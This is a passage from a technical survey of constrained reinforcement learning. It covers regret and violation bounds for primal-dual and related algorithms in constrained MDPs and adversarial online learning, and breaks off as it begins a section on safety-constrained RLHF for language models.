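where C grows as Λ². The potential shrinks until it is of order ηC/τ. In an unknown environment, estimation errors add another term of order ηΛ√K.

But the new saddle point differs slightly from the original one. In the one-state example, the multiplier player's optimality condition is x − 0.5 = τλ, so the saddle-point policy exceeds the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.1, this gives x ≈ 0.596 and λ ≈ 0.96. A smaller τ reduces the bias but also weakens the damping.

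Müller and colleagues bound the violation of policy π_k by

H^(3/2)√(2Φ_k) + τΛ + (H²/ξ + τH log|A|)/Λ.

The last term requires a large cap Λ, while the middle term requires τ to be small compared with 1/Λ. A smaller step size η reduces the estimation error in Φ, but if η is too small, the potential barely shrinks within K episodes. The paper sets τ = K^(−1/7), η proportional to K^(−5/7) and Λ proportional to K^(1/14). The potential is then of order K^(−5/7 + 1/14 + 1/2) = K^(−1/7), so its square root is of order K^(−1/14), as are τΛ and 1/Λ. Over K episodes, this gives strong regret and strong violation of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93.

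This was the first proof that a primal-dual algorithm has sublinear strong regret in an unknown CMDP, but the rate is very slow. After a million episodes the factor K^(−1/14) is still 0.37, compared with 0.001 for K^(−1/2), and it takes 10^14 episodes to fall to 0.1. With τ set for a million episodes, even the regularised saddle point of the one-state example exceeds the limit by 0.13.

The simulations were more encouraging. Müller and colleagues generated a random CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 5 and one constraint. They made high rewards coincide with high costs, because otherwise the constraint would have been easy to satisfy and nothing would have oscillated. Over five runs, the ordinary primal-dual algorithm's policies kept breaking the limit, while the regularised algorithm's oscillations died down. The ordinary algorithm did better on the signed totals and worse on the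 strong ones. Each algorithm used the best of six hyperparameter settings. With the theorem's values, any benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

### A fixed cap

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cap does not need to grow. A cap of 2H log(e|A|)/ξ is high enough that the regularised multiplier λ*_τ always stays below it. The multiplier player's optimality condition then holds as it does in the one-state example, and the saddle-point policy exceeds each limit by at most τ times the corresponding multiplier. The term in 1/Λ disappears, and τ can be proportional to the target error ε instead of ε².

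As a result, the number of episodes needed for the latest policy to reach error ε falls from order 1/ε^14 to order 1/ε^6. For ε = 0.1, this factor falls from 10^14 to 10^6. The full bound is still far from practical because it also contains a factor of H^16/ξ^6, which is 10^16 when H = 10 and ξ = 1.

The analysis also covers linear MDPs and more general function classes. The exact policy update depends on every value estimate the agent has made, so Tran and colleagues approximate it with a softmax policy that has a fixed number of parameters. The approximation error ε_act adds a term of order ε_act^(1/3) to the final error, and running more episodes does not remove this term. In a small linear example with 15,000 policy updates, regularisation again reduced the oscillations considerably.

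### Convergence in a known environment

Another way to stop the circling is for each player to anticipate the other's next move. In an optimistic gradient method (unrelated to optimism about rewards), each player moves along 2g_k − g_{k−1} instead of its current gradient g_k, in effect assuming that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did.

In the one-state example, let u = x − 0.5 and w = λ − 1, and suppose both players take plain gradient steps of size 0.1. Each round changes u by −0.1w and w by 0.1u, which multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point, u² + w², by 1.01. If we ignore the limits on x and λ, after 100 rounds the players are 1.64 times as far from the saddle point as they started. With optimistic steps they are 0.61 times as far, and they keep spiralling inwards.

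Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, prove that optimistic updates with step sizes between 0 and 1/2 converge in the last iterate to a saddle point. They therefore avoid policies that are only best responses to λ*, like the always-risky policy in the example. However, Müller and colleagues note that the proof applies to a hypothetical version of the algorithm whose updates cannot be computed efficiently, and it gives no convergence rate.

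Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, were the first to prove convergence rates for the latest policy when both players update together. Their regularised method, which Müller and colleagues later adapted, needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy updates. Their optimistic method has a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. Both results assume a single constraint, a known environment and episodes that can start in any state. The constants in the linear rate may be arbitrarily large.

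Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, remove the assumption about start states for discounted problems with several constraints. They begin with a method in which the policy player computes a full best response, but to a payoff that includes entropy. In the one-state example this soft best response is

x = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)),

which changes smoothly from risky to safe as the multiplier passes 1. With τ = 0.1 and the same step size of 0.1 as in the original run, the multiplier rises towards 1 without ever crossing it, and near the end its distance from 1 shrinks by a quarter in each round. The policy approaches 0.5 from above. The strong violation never exceeds 10, compared with 255 for the ordinary best response, and the strong regret is zero.

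Computing a soft best response takes many policy updates. Lu and colleagues show that a few are enough if each round starts from the previous policy, because a small change in the multiplier changes the soft best response only slightly. With the squared multiplier term included, the total number of policy updates needed to reach error ε is as follows, up to logarithmic factors.

| Updates per round | Total updates | For ε = 0.01 |
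|---|---|---|
| Enough for an accurate soft best response | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
| One | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| One, after solving the first round accurately | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |
| n, after solving the first round accurately | 1/ε^(2+3/2^n) | between 10⁴ and 10⁷ |

By comparison, Müller and colleagues' rate for a known finite-horizon environment is 1/ε^10, or 10²⁰ for ε = 0.01. The algorithm ends with a short run of policy updates using the last multiplier, and returns the resulting policy. In tests on small problems, it approached the optimum faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating. These results assume Slater's condition and accurate values for each policy. They do not cover exploration, so they do not bound how often an agent breaks the limits while it learns about its environment.

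### A multiplier without memory

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improves the rate for an unknown environment from K^(13/14) to √K without regularisation. In its algorithm, CPD-PO, the multiplier player sets λ_k after each policy choice. It sets λ_k to Λ = (H+1)/ξ if the policy exceeds the limit according to its optimistic estimate, and to zero otherwise, so the multiplier does not accumulate past overruns.

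This makes the multiplier player a best responder, while the policy player is the one that learns. To see why nothing cancels, suppose first that the players know the true values. In round k, the policy player does worse than π* by at least

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) + Λ[V_c(π_k) − b]₊.

As in the general theorem, a policy can gain at most λ* in reward for each unit of overrun. The expression is therefore at least (Λ − λ*)[V_c(π_k) − b]₊, which is never negative. Summing over the rounds gives

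strong regret ≤ R_p and strong violation ≤ R_p/(Λ − λ*).

Since λ* is at most H/ξ, the denominator is at least 1/ξ.

In the one-state example, Λ is (1 + 1)/0.5 = 4. If the policy player uses exponential weights with step size 0.01 and starts at x = 0.9, x takes about 73 rounds to fall to 0.5 and then stays within 0.006 of it. Over 1,000 rounds, the strong violation is about 18 and the strong regret is about 2.

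Because the multiplier can jump between zero and Λ, the policy player needs an algorithm with low regret under arbitrarily changing rewards. Stradi and colleagues use an existing one that updates the policy state by state, without a linear program. Estimation errors add terms of order √K. For one constraint, the strong violation is of order H⁴|S|√(|A|K) in this reference's notation, and the strong regret has an extra factor of 1/ξ. With 20 states, 4 actions and H = 10, the violation bound is about 400,000√K, compared with 1,550√K for OptCMDP. The agent also has to know ξ, and the theorem does not show that the latest policy converges.

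### Safety margins that shrink

The strong violation keeps growing even at the √K rate. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keep it almost constant with an algorithm called FlexDOME, which combines regularisation with a tighter limit. In episode k, FlexDOME uses the limit b − κ_k, where the margin κ_k shrinks as k^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. The regularisation weight τ_k also shrinks as k^(−1/6), and the step size shrinks as k^(−5/6).

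When tightening has to cancel only a signed total, it is enough for the margins to add up to the right amount. For a strong total, the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. Zuo and colleagues bound the violation in episode k by

[H^(3/2)√(2Φ_k) + 4Hτ_k/ξ − κ_k]₊.

Both error terms shrink at least as fast as k^(−1/6), so a large enough margin eventually exceeds their sum, and the bound is zero from then on. The strong violation is therefore constant up to logarithms. The margin also lowers the reward by up to Hκ_k/ξ per episode, so the strong regret is of order K^(5/6). Zuo and colleagues find that, within this approach, no other choice of decay rates would reduce the strong regret to √K.

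The main algorithms with multipliers compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Proof that the latest policy converges | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √K | √K | No | A strictly safe policy and its margin |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) | Yes | ξ, to set the step size and cap |
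| CPD-PO (2024) | √K | √K | No | ξ |
| FlexDOME (2026) | K^(5/6) | Constant | Yes | ξ, to set the cap |

FlexDOME's constant is very large. The proof allows a violation of up to H in every episode until the margin has fallen to ξ/2, which takes on the order of (H³C)³ episodes, where C is another constant that depends on problem size. With H = 10 and C = 1, that is on the order of a billion episodes. Zuo and colleagues also state that the latest policy stays within the limit and comes within order ε of the optimal reward after about 1/ε⁴ iterations. That figure seems to leave out estimation error. In their main proof, this error shrinks only as k^(−1/6), so reducing it to order ε takes about 1/ε⁶ episodes.

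The experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 5. With C = 1, the theorem's margin would start above 40, but the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 5, so the experiments used the margin multiplied by 10^(−5). Over five runs, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero, while those of two other primal-dual methods kept adding up. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back, so the margin alone was not enough to prevent them.

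### Keeping the multiplier at deployment

In some tasks, a later saving can make up for an overrun. For example, a device with a monthly energy allowance can use more than its share one day and less the next. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues use the oscillation for such problems. They add the multiplier λ to the state, so that a single policy learns how to act for every value of λ. After training, the multiplier keeps rising and falling with the costs the agent incurs, and the policy responds to its current value.

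In the one-state example, this reproduces the original run, and over time the agent takes each action half the time, as the optimal policy does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that runs the multiplier updates in this way samples its actions from the optimal policy, even when no fixed weighting of reward and cost would lead to that policy. Unlike a mixed policy, this method doesn't require storing old policies. But it controls only the accumulated cost, so it would be a poor choice if the cost represented collisions.

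A state can also record the accumulated cost directly. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does this for tasks that never restart. It changes the reward at each step by the difference between a potential function's values at the running balance before and after the action. Over many steps these differences cancel except for the first and last values, which lets the proof bound regret and violation together. The potential has bounded slope, so no single step can change the reward by a huge amount. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues instead gives a reward of minus infinity once the allowance has run out. Its goal is stricter than any of the bounds above, because the agent must stay within its allowance with probability 1 and not just on average.

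## Rewards and constraints that change over time

In most of the settings so far, the players repeat the same game in every round. The reset-free problem was an exception, but its games shared a saddle point. Many tasks change in ways that rule this out. Customers may pay more for a product in December than in January, and a delivery robot may use more energy in bad weather. In round k, policy π then has its own expected reward V_r^k(π) and its own overrun g_k(π), meaning its expected cost minus the limit. The payoff is

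L_k(π,λ) = V_r^k(π) − λg_k(π).

Stochastic rewards and costs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Their averages define a single game, so the earlier theorem applies up to sampling error. Adversarial rewards and costs can follow any sequence, whether or not an opponent chooses it. Both players can still keep their regret low, but this no longer implies low reward regret and low violation.

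### Where the proof breaks

Let π* now be the fixed policy with the highest total reward among those that meet the limit on average over all K rounds. When we add the players' regrets, the payoffs they obtained still cancel. But π* may overrun the limit in some rounds, which leaves an extra term:

reward regret = R_p + R_d(0) + Σ_k λ_k g_k(π*).

If the multiplier is constant, the extra term cannot be positive, because the overruns of π* sum to at most zero. The term is positive if the multiplier is high mainly in the rounds where π* overruns.

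For example, take the one-state problem with its limit of 0.5, and suppose the risky action has a cost of 0 in the first 500 rounds and 1 in the last 500. Always choosing risky then meets the limit on average and earns a reward of 1,000. Suppose the multiplier player chooses 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while the policy player chooses risky in the first half and alternates between the two actions in the second. The policy player has no regret because both actions have a payoff of 0.5 when the multiplier is 1. The multiplier player has no regret because the average cost in the second half equals the limit. But the policy player earns only 500 + 250 = 750. The extra term is 500 × 1 × 0.5 = 250, which is the entire shortfall from 1,000.

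The bound on violation has a different problem, because it relied on a multiplier λ* at which no policy has a higher payoff than π* in any round. When rewards change, a player that follows the changes can get a higher payoff than π* without exceeding the limit. In the regret, this extra payoff can offset a large violation later.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the loss

In the example, an agent that tracked its unspent allowance could have kept choosing the risky action. This would not work if the costly rounds came first. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that, in general, an agent cannot both meet a changing constraint on average and earn as much as the best fixed policy that meets it. Their proof uses a game with two actions, two kinds of round and a limit of 0 on average cost.

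| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| First action | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Second action | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

If at most half of the rounds are hard, always choosing the first action meets the limit and earns 1 per round. If all rounds are hard, the agent can choose the first action only half the time, and it earns 0 on average.

The opponent makes every round hard until the agent has chosen the first action in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then makes as many rounds easy as it just made hard, and repeats the cycle. To respect the limit, the agent must eventually let its share of first actions fall that low, because the hard rounds might never end. But at the end of each cycle, exactly half of all rounds have been hard, so the agent could have chosen the first action throughout without breaking the limit. Its actual share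 is at most 7/8, since it was at most 3/4 before the latest easy rounds and these make up at most half of the total. The second action never earns more than 0, so the agent has lost at least 1/8 per round.

Mannor and colleagues also determine how much average reward the agent can guarantee. Let r*(q) be the best average reward of any fixed policy that meets the limit when a fraction q of the rounds are hard. The agent can attain the largest convex function that never exceeds r*, and with a single constraint it cannot do better. In the example this function is 1 − q, so the agent can guarantee only 1/2 instead of 1 when half of the rounds are hard.

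If the opponent affects only the rewards, the set of feasible policies does not change. Each policy's average reward is linear in q, so the maximum over these policies, r*(q), is already convex, and the agent can attain r* itself. Changing rewards are therefore much easier to handle than changing constraints.

### LagrangeBwK: the Lagrangian game with a budget

When sublinear regret is impossible, an algorithm can still guarantee a fraction of the best reward. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, took this approach to repeated decisions under a budget. In each round the agent picks one of |A| actions and sees only that action's reward and its use of each resource, all between 0 and 1. Play stops after K rounds or when a resource runs out. A shop with a fixed stock, for example, might choose a price for each customer. If the budget for each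 resource is B, the limit per round is b = B/K.

Their algorithm, LagrangeBwK, first addresses stochastic outcomes. The policy player picks an action a, the multiplier player picks a resource i, and the payoff is

r(a) + 1 − c_i(a)/b.

This is the ordinary Lagrangian with a multiplier of 1/b on resource i and zero on the others. Every action uses exactly b of a dummy resource, so the multiplier player can choose that resource to impose no penalty.

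The multipliers never need to exceed 1/b because the agent can always do nothing, which earns no reward and uses no resources. This gives a Slater gap of b, which the agent knows in advance, and rewards are at most 1, so λ* is at most 1/b. In an earlier example, a cap equal to this kind of bound was too low to prevent violations. It is high enough here because play stops when a resource runs out. To see this, let v be the value of the game, which is the best expected reward per round, and let R be the sum of the players' regrets and the sampling error. Since average play is nearly optimal, for every resource i and after any number of rounds τ,

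Σ_{k≤τ} [r_k + 1 − c_{k,i}/b] ≥ τv − R.

If resource i runs out after τ rounds, the agent has used at least bK of it, and so

Σ_{k≤τ} r_k ≥ τv − τ + K − R = Kv + (K − τ)(1 − v) − R ≥ Kv − R.

The agent loses nothing by stopping early, because when a resource runs out early, the penalty for using it already makes up for the remaining rounds. If exponential weights sets the multipliers and a bandit version of the same method chooses the actions, R is of order √(|A|K)/b, up to logarithmic factors.

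When outcomes are adversarial, the agent must decide how much of its budget to save without knowing what comes later. Immorlica and colleagues give an example with K rounds and a budget of K/2, in which the agent can either do nothing or spend one unit in each round. Spending earns 1/2 per round in the first half. In the second half, it earns either 1 in every round or 0 in every round. If the agent spends a fraction x of its budget in the first half, it earns K/2 − xK/4 in the first case and xK/4 in the second. The best fixed mix of the two actions earns 3K/8 in the first case and K/4 in the second. The best compromise is x = 4/5, for which the best fixed mix earns 5/4 times as much as the agent in both cases.

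An extension of this example proves that the factor must grow at least as fast as log K in general, and there is an algorithm that matches this bound. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the algorithm draws the scale of the multipliers at random instead of fixing it at 1/b, and it needs a completely new analysis because the theory of repeated zero-sum games no longer applies. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) shows that a constant factor is possible if the budget grows at least in proportion to K.

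### Two players without regret and a linear violation

When the constraints are budgets, the agent can avoid violating them by stopping. Bernasconi and colleagues study bandits with general constraints, where costs can be negative and play continues to the end. They show that both players can then have no regret while the constraint violation grows linearly.

Their example has a limit of 0, three actions and three phases of K/3 rounds. The safe action always earns 0 and costs −ξ. The early action earns 1 in the first phase and 0 afterwards, and the late action earns 1 in the second phase and 0 otherwise. Both of these actions cost 0 in the first two phases and ξ in the third. The policy player chooses early in the first phase and late in the other two. The multiplier player chooses 0 in the first two phases and its cap Λ in the third. With K = 3,000, ξ = 0.5 and Λ = 1/ξ = 2, the payoffs per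 round are as follows.

| | Phase 1 (λ = 0) | Phase 2 (λ = 0) | Phase 3 (λ = 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Always early | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always late | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Policy player | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1,000 |

The policy player has zero regret, because no fixed action does better than its play. The multiplier player also has zero regret, because its choice makes no difference in the first two phases and it sets the multiplier to the maximum in the third. But the policy player exceeds the limit by 0.5 in each of the last 1,000 rounds, for a total violation of 500.

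For a general cap, the policy player's regret against the safe action is

(K/3)(Λξ) − (K/3)(2 − Λξ) = (K/3)(2Λξ − 2),

which is at most zero only if Λ ≤ 1/ξ. The published proof also assumes that Λ is at least 1/ξ, so it covers exactly one value, Λ = 1/ξ. The example as stated in the paper has a cost of 1 in the third phase, where the proof uses ξ. With a cost of 1, the regret is at most zero only if Λ ≤ 2/(1 + ξ), which is below 1/ξ whenever ξ < 1.

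The policy player can play badly in the third phase and still have low regret because of its lead from the first two. At the end of the second phase it has 2,000 and the best fixed action has 1,000, so its regret is −K/3. The paper gives −2K/3, which is the regret against the safe action alone. This larger lead matters more in the third phase, because the player should then switch to the safe action. The safe action gains 2 per round on the late action, so it needs 500 rounds to catch up. Exponential weights compares the actions' running totals, so it would keep choosing the wrong actions for about that long.

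A higher cap Λ makes the violation smaller, but it is still linear in K. If Λ is above 1/ξ, the policy player can choose late for the first K/(3Λξ) rounds of the third phase, while the multiplier is Λ, and then alternate between late and safe while the multiplier is 0. Both players' regrets are again at most zero, and the violation is K/(3Λ). The violation in the crude bound for an unknown λ* also fell only in proportion to 1/Λ.

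### Low regret on every interval

In the third phase alone, the policy player does worse than the safe action by 2 per round. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require low regret on every interval of rounds, a property called weak adaptivity. A player with this property must switch to the safe action soon after the third phase begins, however large a lead it built up earlier.

Low interval regret also keeps the multiplier bounded without a cap, so the agent does not need to know ξ, even when payoffs are adversarial. To see why, suppose there is one constraint, with overruns between −1 and 1, and a safe policy with g_k ≤ −ξ in every round. Suppose also that the policy player's regret on any interval is at most P²R, where P is the largest payoff in absolute value on that interval and R is of order √(|A|K). The multiplier player takes gradient steps of size η = 1/(800R).

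Suppose the multiplier reaches 12/ξ, and consider the last stretch of n rounds over which it climbs there from 2/ξ. Each step satisfies

λ_{k+1}² − λ_k² = 2ηλ_k g_k + η²g_k².

Adding these up gives

Σ λ_k g_k ≥ 70/(ηξ²) − ηn/2.

Rewards are at most 1, so the policy player's total payoff over the stretch is at most n + ηn/2 − 70/(ηξ²). The safe policy's payoff is at least λ_kξ ≥ 2 in every round, or 2n in total. The policy player's regret on the stretch is therefore at least 70/(ηξ²) = 56,000R/ξ². But payoffs on the stretch are at most 14/ξ in size, so the regret can be at most 196R/ξ². These two bounds contradict each other, so the multiplier never reaches that level. The factor 1/ξ² cancels from the two bounds, which is why the step size does not depend on ξ.

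Other remedies do require knowing ξ. For example, an agent that reserved the last rounds to offset its earlier violation would need ξ to decide when to start. Estimating ξ from the first few rounds would not help, because adversarial costs may change afterwards.

The constants in this proof are large. Since the multiplier stays below 13/ξ, the violation is at most 13/(ξη) = 10,400R/ξ. With three actions and ξ = 0.5, this bound is about 36,000√K, even ignoring logarithmic factors. It falls below one unit per round only after 1.3 billion rounds.

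### The fraction of reward that remains possible

With adversarial rewards and constraints, Bernasconi and colleagues give an algorithm that earns at least a fraction ξ/(1 + ξ) of the reward of the best fixed action, minus a term of order √K/ξ². This holds even if that action violates the constraint. If the rewards and costs are stochastic, the same algorithm has regret of order √K, and using it doesn't require knowing which case applies. Researchers call this a best-of-both-worlds guarantee.

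The fraction comes from a suitable comparison policy. Choose the best action with probability ξ/(1 + ξ) and the safe policy otherwise. The best action overruns the limit by at most 1, so the mixture's expected overrun in any round is at most

ξ/(1 + ξ) × 1 − 1/(1 + ξ) × ξ = 0.

This mixture stays within the limit in every round, so the extra term that made the proof at the start of this section fail cannot be positive. Low regret against the mixture then guarantees the mixture's reward, which is at least ξ/(1 + ξ) of the best action's reward, or a third when ξ = 0.5. With a budget, mixing the best action with doing nothing similarly guarantees a fraction b of the best action's reward.

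No algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger fraction. The argument uses two cases that are identical in the first half, where a productive action has reward 1 and cost 1, and a saving action has reward 0 and cost −ξ. In the first case, the productive action has reward 0 and cost −1 in the second half, so always choosing it meets the limit on average and earns K/2. In the second case, the productive action doesn't change, but the saving action has a cost close to 0 in the second half.

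Because the second case is possible, the agent must have nearly balanced its costs by the halfway point. If it has chosen the productive action N times by then, N − ξ(K/2 − N) can be at most slightly above zero, so N is at most about ξ/(1 + ξ) × K/2. In the first case, N is also the agent's total reward, so that reward is at most about the stated fraction of K/2. (The inequality in the paper's theorem is reversed, but the proof is for this result.) Always choosing the productive action meets the limit on average in the first case, so the bound also holds when the agent is compared only with feasible policies.

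### Constraints that change in a CMDP

Work on CMDPs usually assumes that rewards and costs change between episodes while the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) introduced the first algorithm of this kind for adversarial constraints, which uses the game between policies and multipliers. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and Castiglioni, 2024), this algorithm has two drawbacks. It needs to see the rewards and costs of all actions after each episode, including those the agent did not take, and it solves a convex optimisation problem over occupancy measures.

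Stradi and colleagues update the policy directly, and their agent sees only the rewards and costs along its own path. With stochastic constraints, regret and violation are of order √K. With adversarial constraints, violation is still of order √K, and the agent earns a fraction of the best feasible reward that is again of order ξ/(1 + ξ). The √K bounds contain a factor of 1/ξ².

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* removes this factor by dropping the multiplier player, which leaves no multiplier to keep bounded. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, estimates which occupancy measures satisfy the constraints and takes mirror-descent steps within that set. The cost estimates must work whether or not the costs change over time. On the N-th visit to a state-action pair, WC-OPS moves its cost estimate towards the new observation by a fraction (1 + Γ)/N. With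 Γ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of all observations. Γ stays at zero while the total violation is no larger than chance could explain, which is of order √K, and then grows with the excess. On the 100th visit, the new observation has a weight of 1% if Γ = 0 and 21% if Γ = 20, so old costs quickly lose weight if the agent keeps breaking the limit.

With stochastic constraints, WC-OPS has regret and strong violation of order √K, even if no policy satisfies the constraints strictly. With adversarial constraints, its signed violation is of order √K, again without Slater's condition. In that setting the algorithm is guaranteed a fraction ξ/(1 + ξ) of the unconstrained optimal reward, a harder benchmark than in Stradi and colleagues' earlier result. But ξ is a stricter margin here, because a safe policy must have it in every episode at every state-action pair it can reach, while the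 earlier result only required a margin on the episode's total cost.

### Changing rewards and a drift argument

If only the rewards are adversarial, the set of feasible policies is fixed and sublinear regret is possible again. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies this case for the linear-mixture models introduced earlier. The agent sees the whole reward function after each episode, and the cost function is fixed and known.

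The bound on reward regret carries over from the general theorem because π* stays within the limit in every episode, but the bound on violation does not carry over. For each episode's rewards, strong duality gives an inequality for that episode's best policy, whereas π* is only the best on average. To use the old proof, the agent would need low regret against a different policy in each episode, which is generally impossible because it sees the rewards too late.

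A modified version of the three-phase example shows that ordinary no-regret play can fail when only the rewards change. In this version, the early and late actions meet the limit exactly in all three phases, and an added wasteful action always earns nothing and overruns the limit by ξ. If the policy player chooses the wasteful action in the third phase, its total payoff is 1,000, the same as for always choosing safe, early or late. Both players have zero regret, but the violation is still 500.

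Yu and colleagues replace strong duality with a drift argument, which shows directly that a large multiplier tends to fall. A bounded multiplier then limits the violation, as it did for gradient descent without a cap. Their algorithm, PD-POWERS, updates the multiplier by

λ_{k+1} = [(1 − αηH³)λ_k + η(ĝ_k − αH³ − 2θH²)]₊,

where ĝ_k is the estimated overrun, α and η are the step sizes of the policy and the multiplier, and θ is a small mixing probability. Before each policy update, the agent mixes its policy with uniform play, giving uniform play the weight θ.

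The terms containing α and θ account for how the policy changes between episodes. In convex optimisation without states, the multiplier player can add the predicted change in cost to its update. Here that change depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the algorithm uses a lower bound on the change (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026, *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*).

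Let π̄ be a policy with margin ξ, and let D_k be the expected total KL divergence between its action probabilities and the agent's over an episode. Write D̃_k for the same quantity after mixing. The drift inequality is

½(λ_{k+1}² − λ_k²) ≤ −ηξλ_k + C + (η/α)(D̃_k − D_{k+1}),

with C of order ηH². The first term on the right comes from comparing the agent with π̄, whose payoff grows by ξ for each unit of the multiplier. Over many episodes, most of the divergences cancel. On a stretch of about H√K episodes, the first term outweighs the rest if the multiplier is above order H²/ξ, up to logarithms, so the multiplier comes back down. Mixing with uniform play keeps the divergences finite, since otherwise the agent's policy could give almost no probability to an action that π̄ needs. In effect, the agent has low regret against π̄ on every long stretch, which is the property that the players in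 the three-phase example lacked.

The agent does not need to know ξ or π̄, and the argument depends on the rewards only through their size. With d features, the regret and the signed violation are both of order √(d²H³K) when d is large enough. This condition is demanding, requiring about 3,200 features when H = 10 and ξ = 1. With 100 features, √(d²H³K) is about 3,200√K, but the regret bound also contains the term H⁵√K/ξ², which is 100,000√K. In 20 simulated runs of 2,000 episodes each, PD-POWERS had the best overall regret and violation of the four methods tested.

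In their other 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues prove bounds of order K^(3/4) for linear CMDPs with stochastic costs that the agent must learn. The rate is slower than √K because of the mixing step. Each time the agent mixes in uniform play, its policy becomes more complicated, and the proof has to cover every policy that could result. The algorithm therefore mixes only once every K^(3/4) episodes, or about K^(1/4) times. Even so, the number of possible policies widens the confidence margins by a factor of K^(1/4), which raises the bound from √K to K^(3/4).

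### Meeting the limit in every episode

All the CMDP bounds in this section for adversarial constraints, and both of Yu and colleagues' results, let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability, when rewards are adversarial and costs are stochastic. The agent starts with a policy it knows is safe by a margin ξ₀, which may be much smaller than the largest possible margin ξ.

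The method uses a mixing rule instead of multipliers. Before each episode, the agent computes a pessimistic estimate of the learned policy's cost. If the limit is 1, the estimate is 1.5 and the safe policy has a cost of at most 0.5, the agent follows the safe policy with probability 1/2, which keeps the expected cost at or below 1. It still runs the learned policy in half of such episodes, so its estimates improve.

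An earlier version of this method had regret of order √K/ξ₀² when ξ₀ is below 1, which is very large if the starting policy has little margin. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the starting policy to find one with a margin of at least ξ/2, then relies on the new policy. The search takes on the order of 1/(ξ₀ξ) episodes. This reduces the regret to order √K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ), and a lower bound shows that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With ξ₀ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, the coefficient of √K falls from 10,000 to 2.

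The following table shows only how the bounds in each setting depend on K, the budget per round b and the margins. Violations are signed unless they are zero.

| Setting | What is adversarial | What must exist | Reward guarantee | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets, LagrangeBwK | Nothing | A do-nothing action | Regret √K/b | None, since play stops |
| Budgets, adversarial version | Rewards and costs | A do-nothing action | A fraction of order 1/log K | None, since play stops |
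| Single decisions, low interval regret | Rewards and costs | A policy with margin ξ in every round | ξ/(1+ξ) of the unconstrained optimum, minus √K/ξ² | √K/ξ |
| CMDP, policy optimisation | Rewards and costs | A policy with margin ξ in every episode | About ξ/(1+ξ) of the feasible optimum, minus √K/ξ² | √K/ξ² |
| CMDP, WC-OPS | Rewards and costs | For the reward guarantee, a policy with margin ξ at every state-action pair it reaches | ξ/(1+ξ) of the unconstrained optimum, minus √K | √K |
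| Linear-mixture CMDP, PD-POWERS | Rewards | A policy with margin ξ | Regret √K/ξ² | √K/ξ |
| Linear CMDP, occasional mixing | Rewards | A policy with margin ξ | Regret K^(3/4) | K^(3/4)/ξ |
| CMDP, MA-OPS | Rewards | A known policy with margin ξ₀ | Regret √K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ) | None |

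## Training language models under a safety constraint

Developers of language models want answers that are helpful but not harmful, and these aims conflict when a user asks how to do something dangerous. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model is trained to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The constrained version uses two learned scores, r(x,y) for how helpful answer y is as a reply to prompt x and c(x,y) for how harmful it is. It aims to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit.

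The language model is the policy, which gives each answer a probability π(y|x). If we treat a whole answer as one action, every episode consists of a single decision, with the prompt as the start state. The payoff of the game is

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ(V_c(π) − b).

The new term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model π_ref. It equals β times the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions, averaged over prompts. Without the penalty, the policy player could find odd texts that score well only because the learned scores are unreliable on them.

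### Safe RLHF

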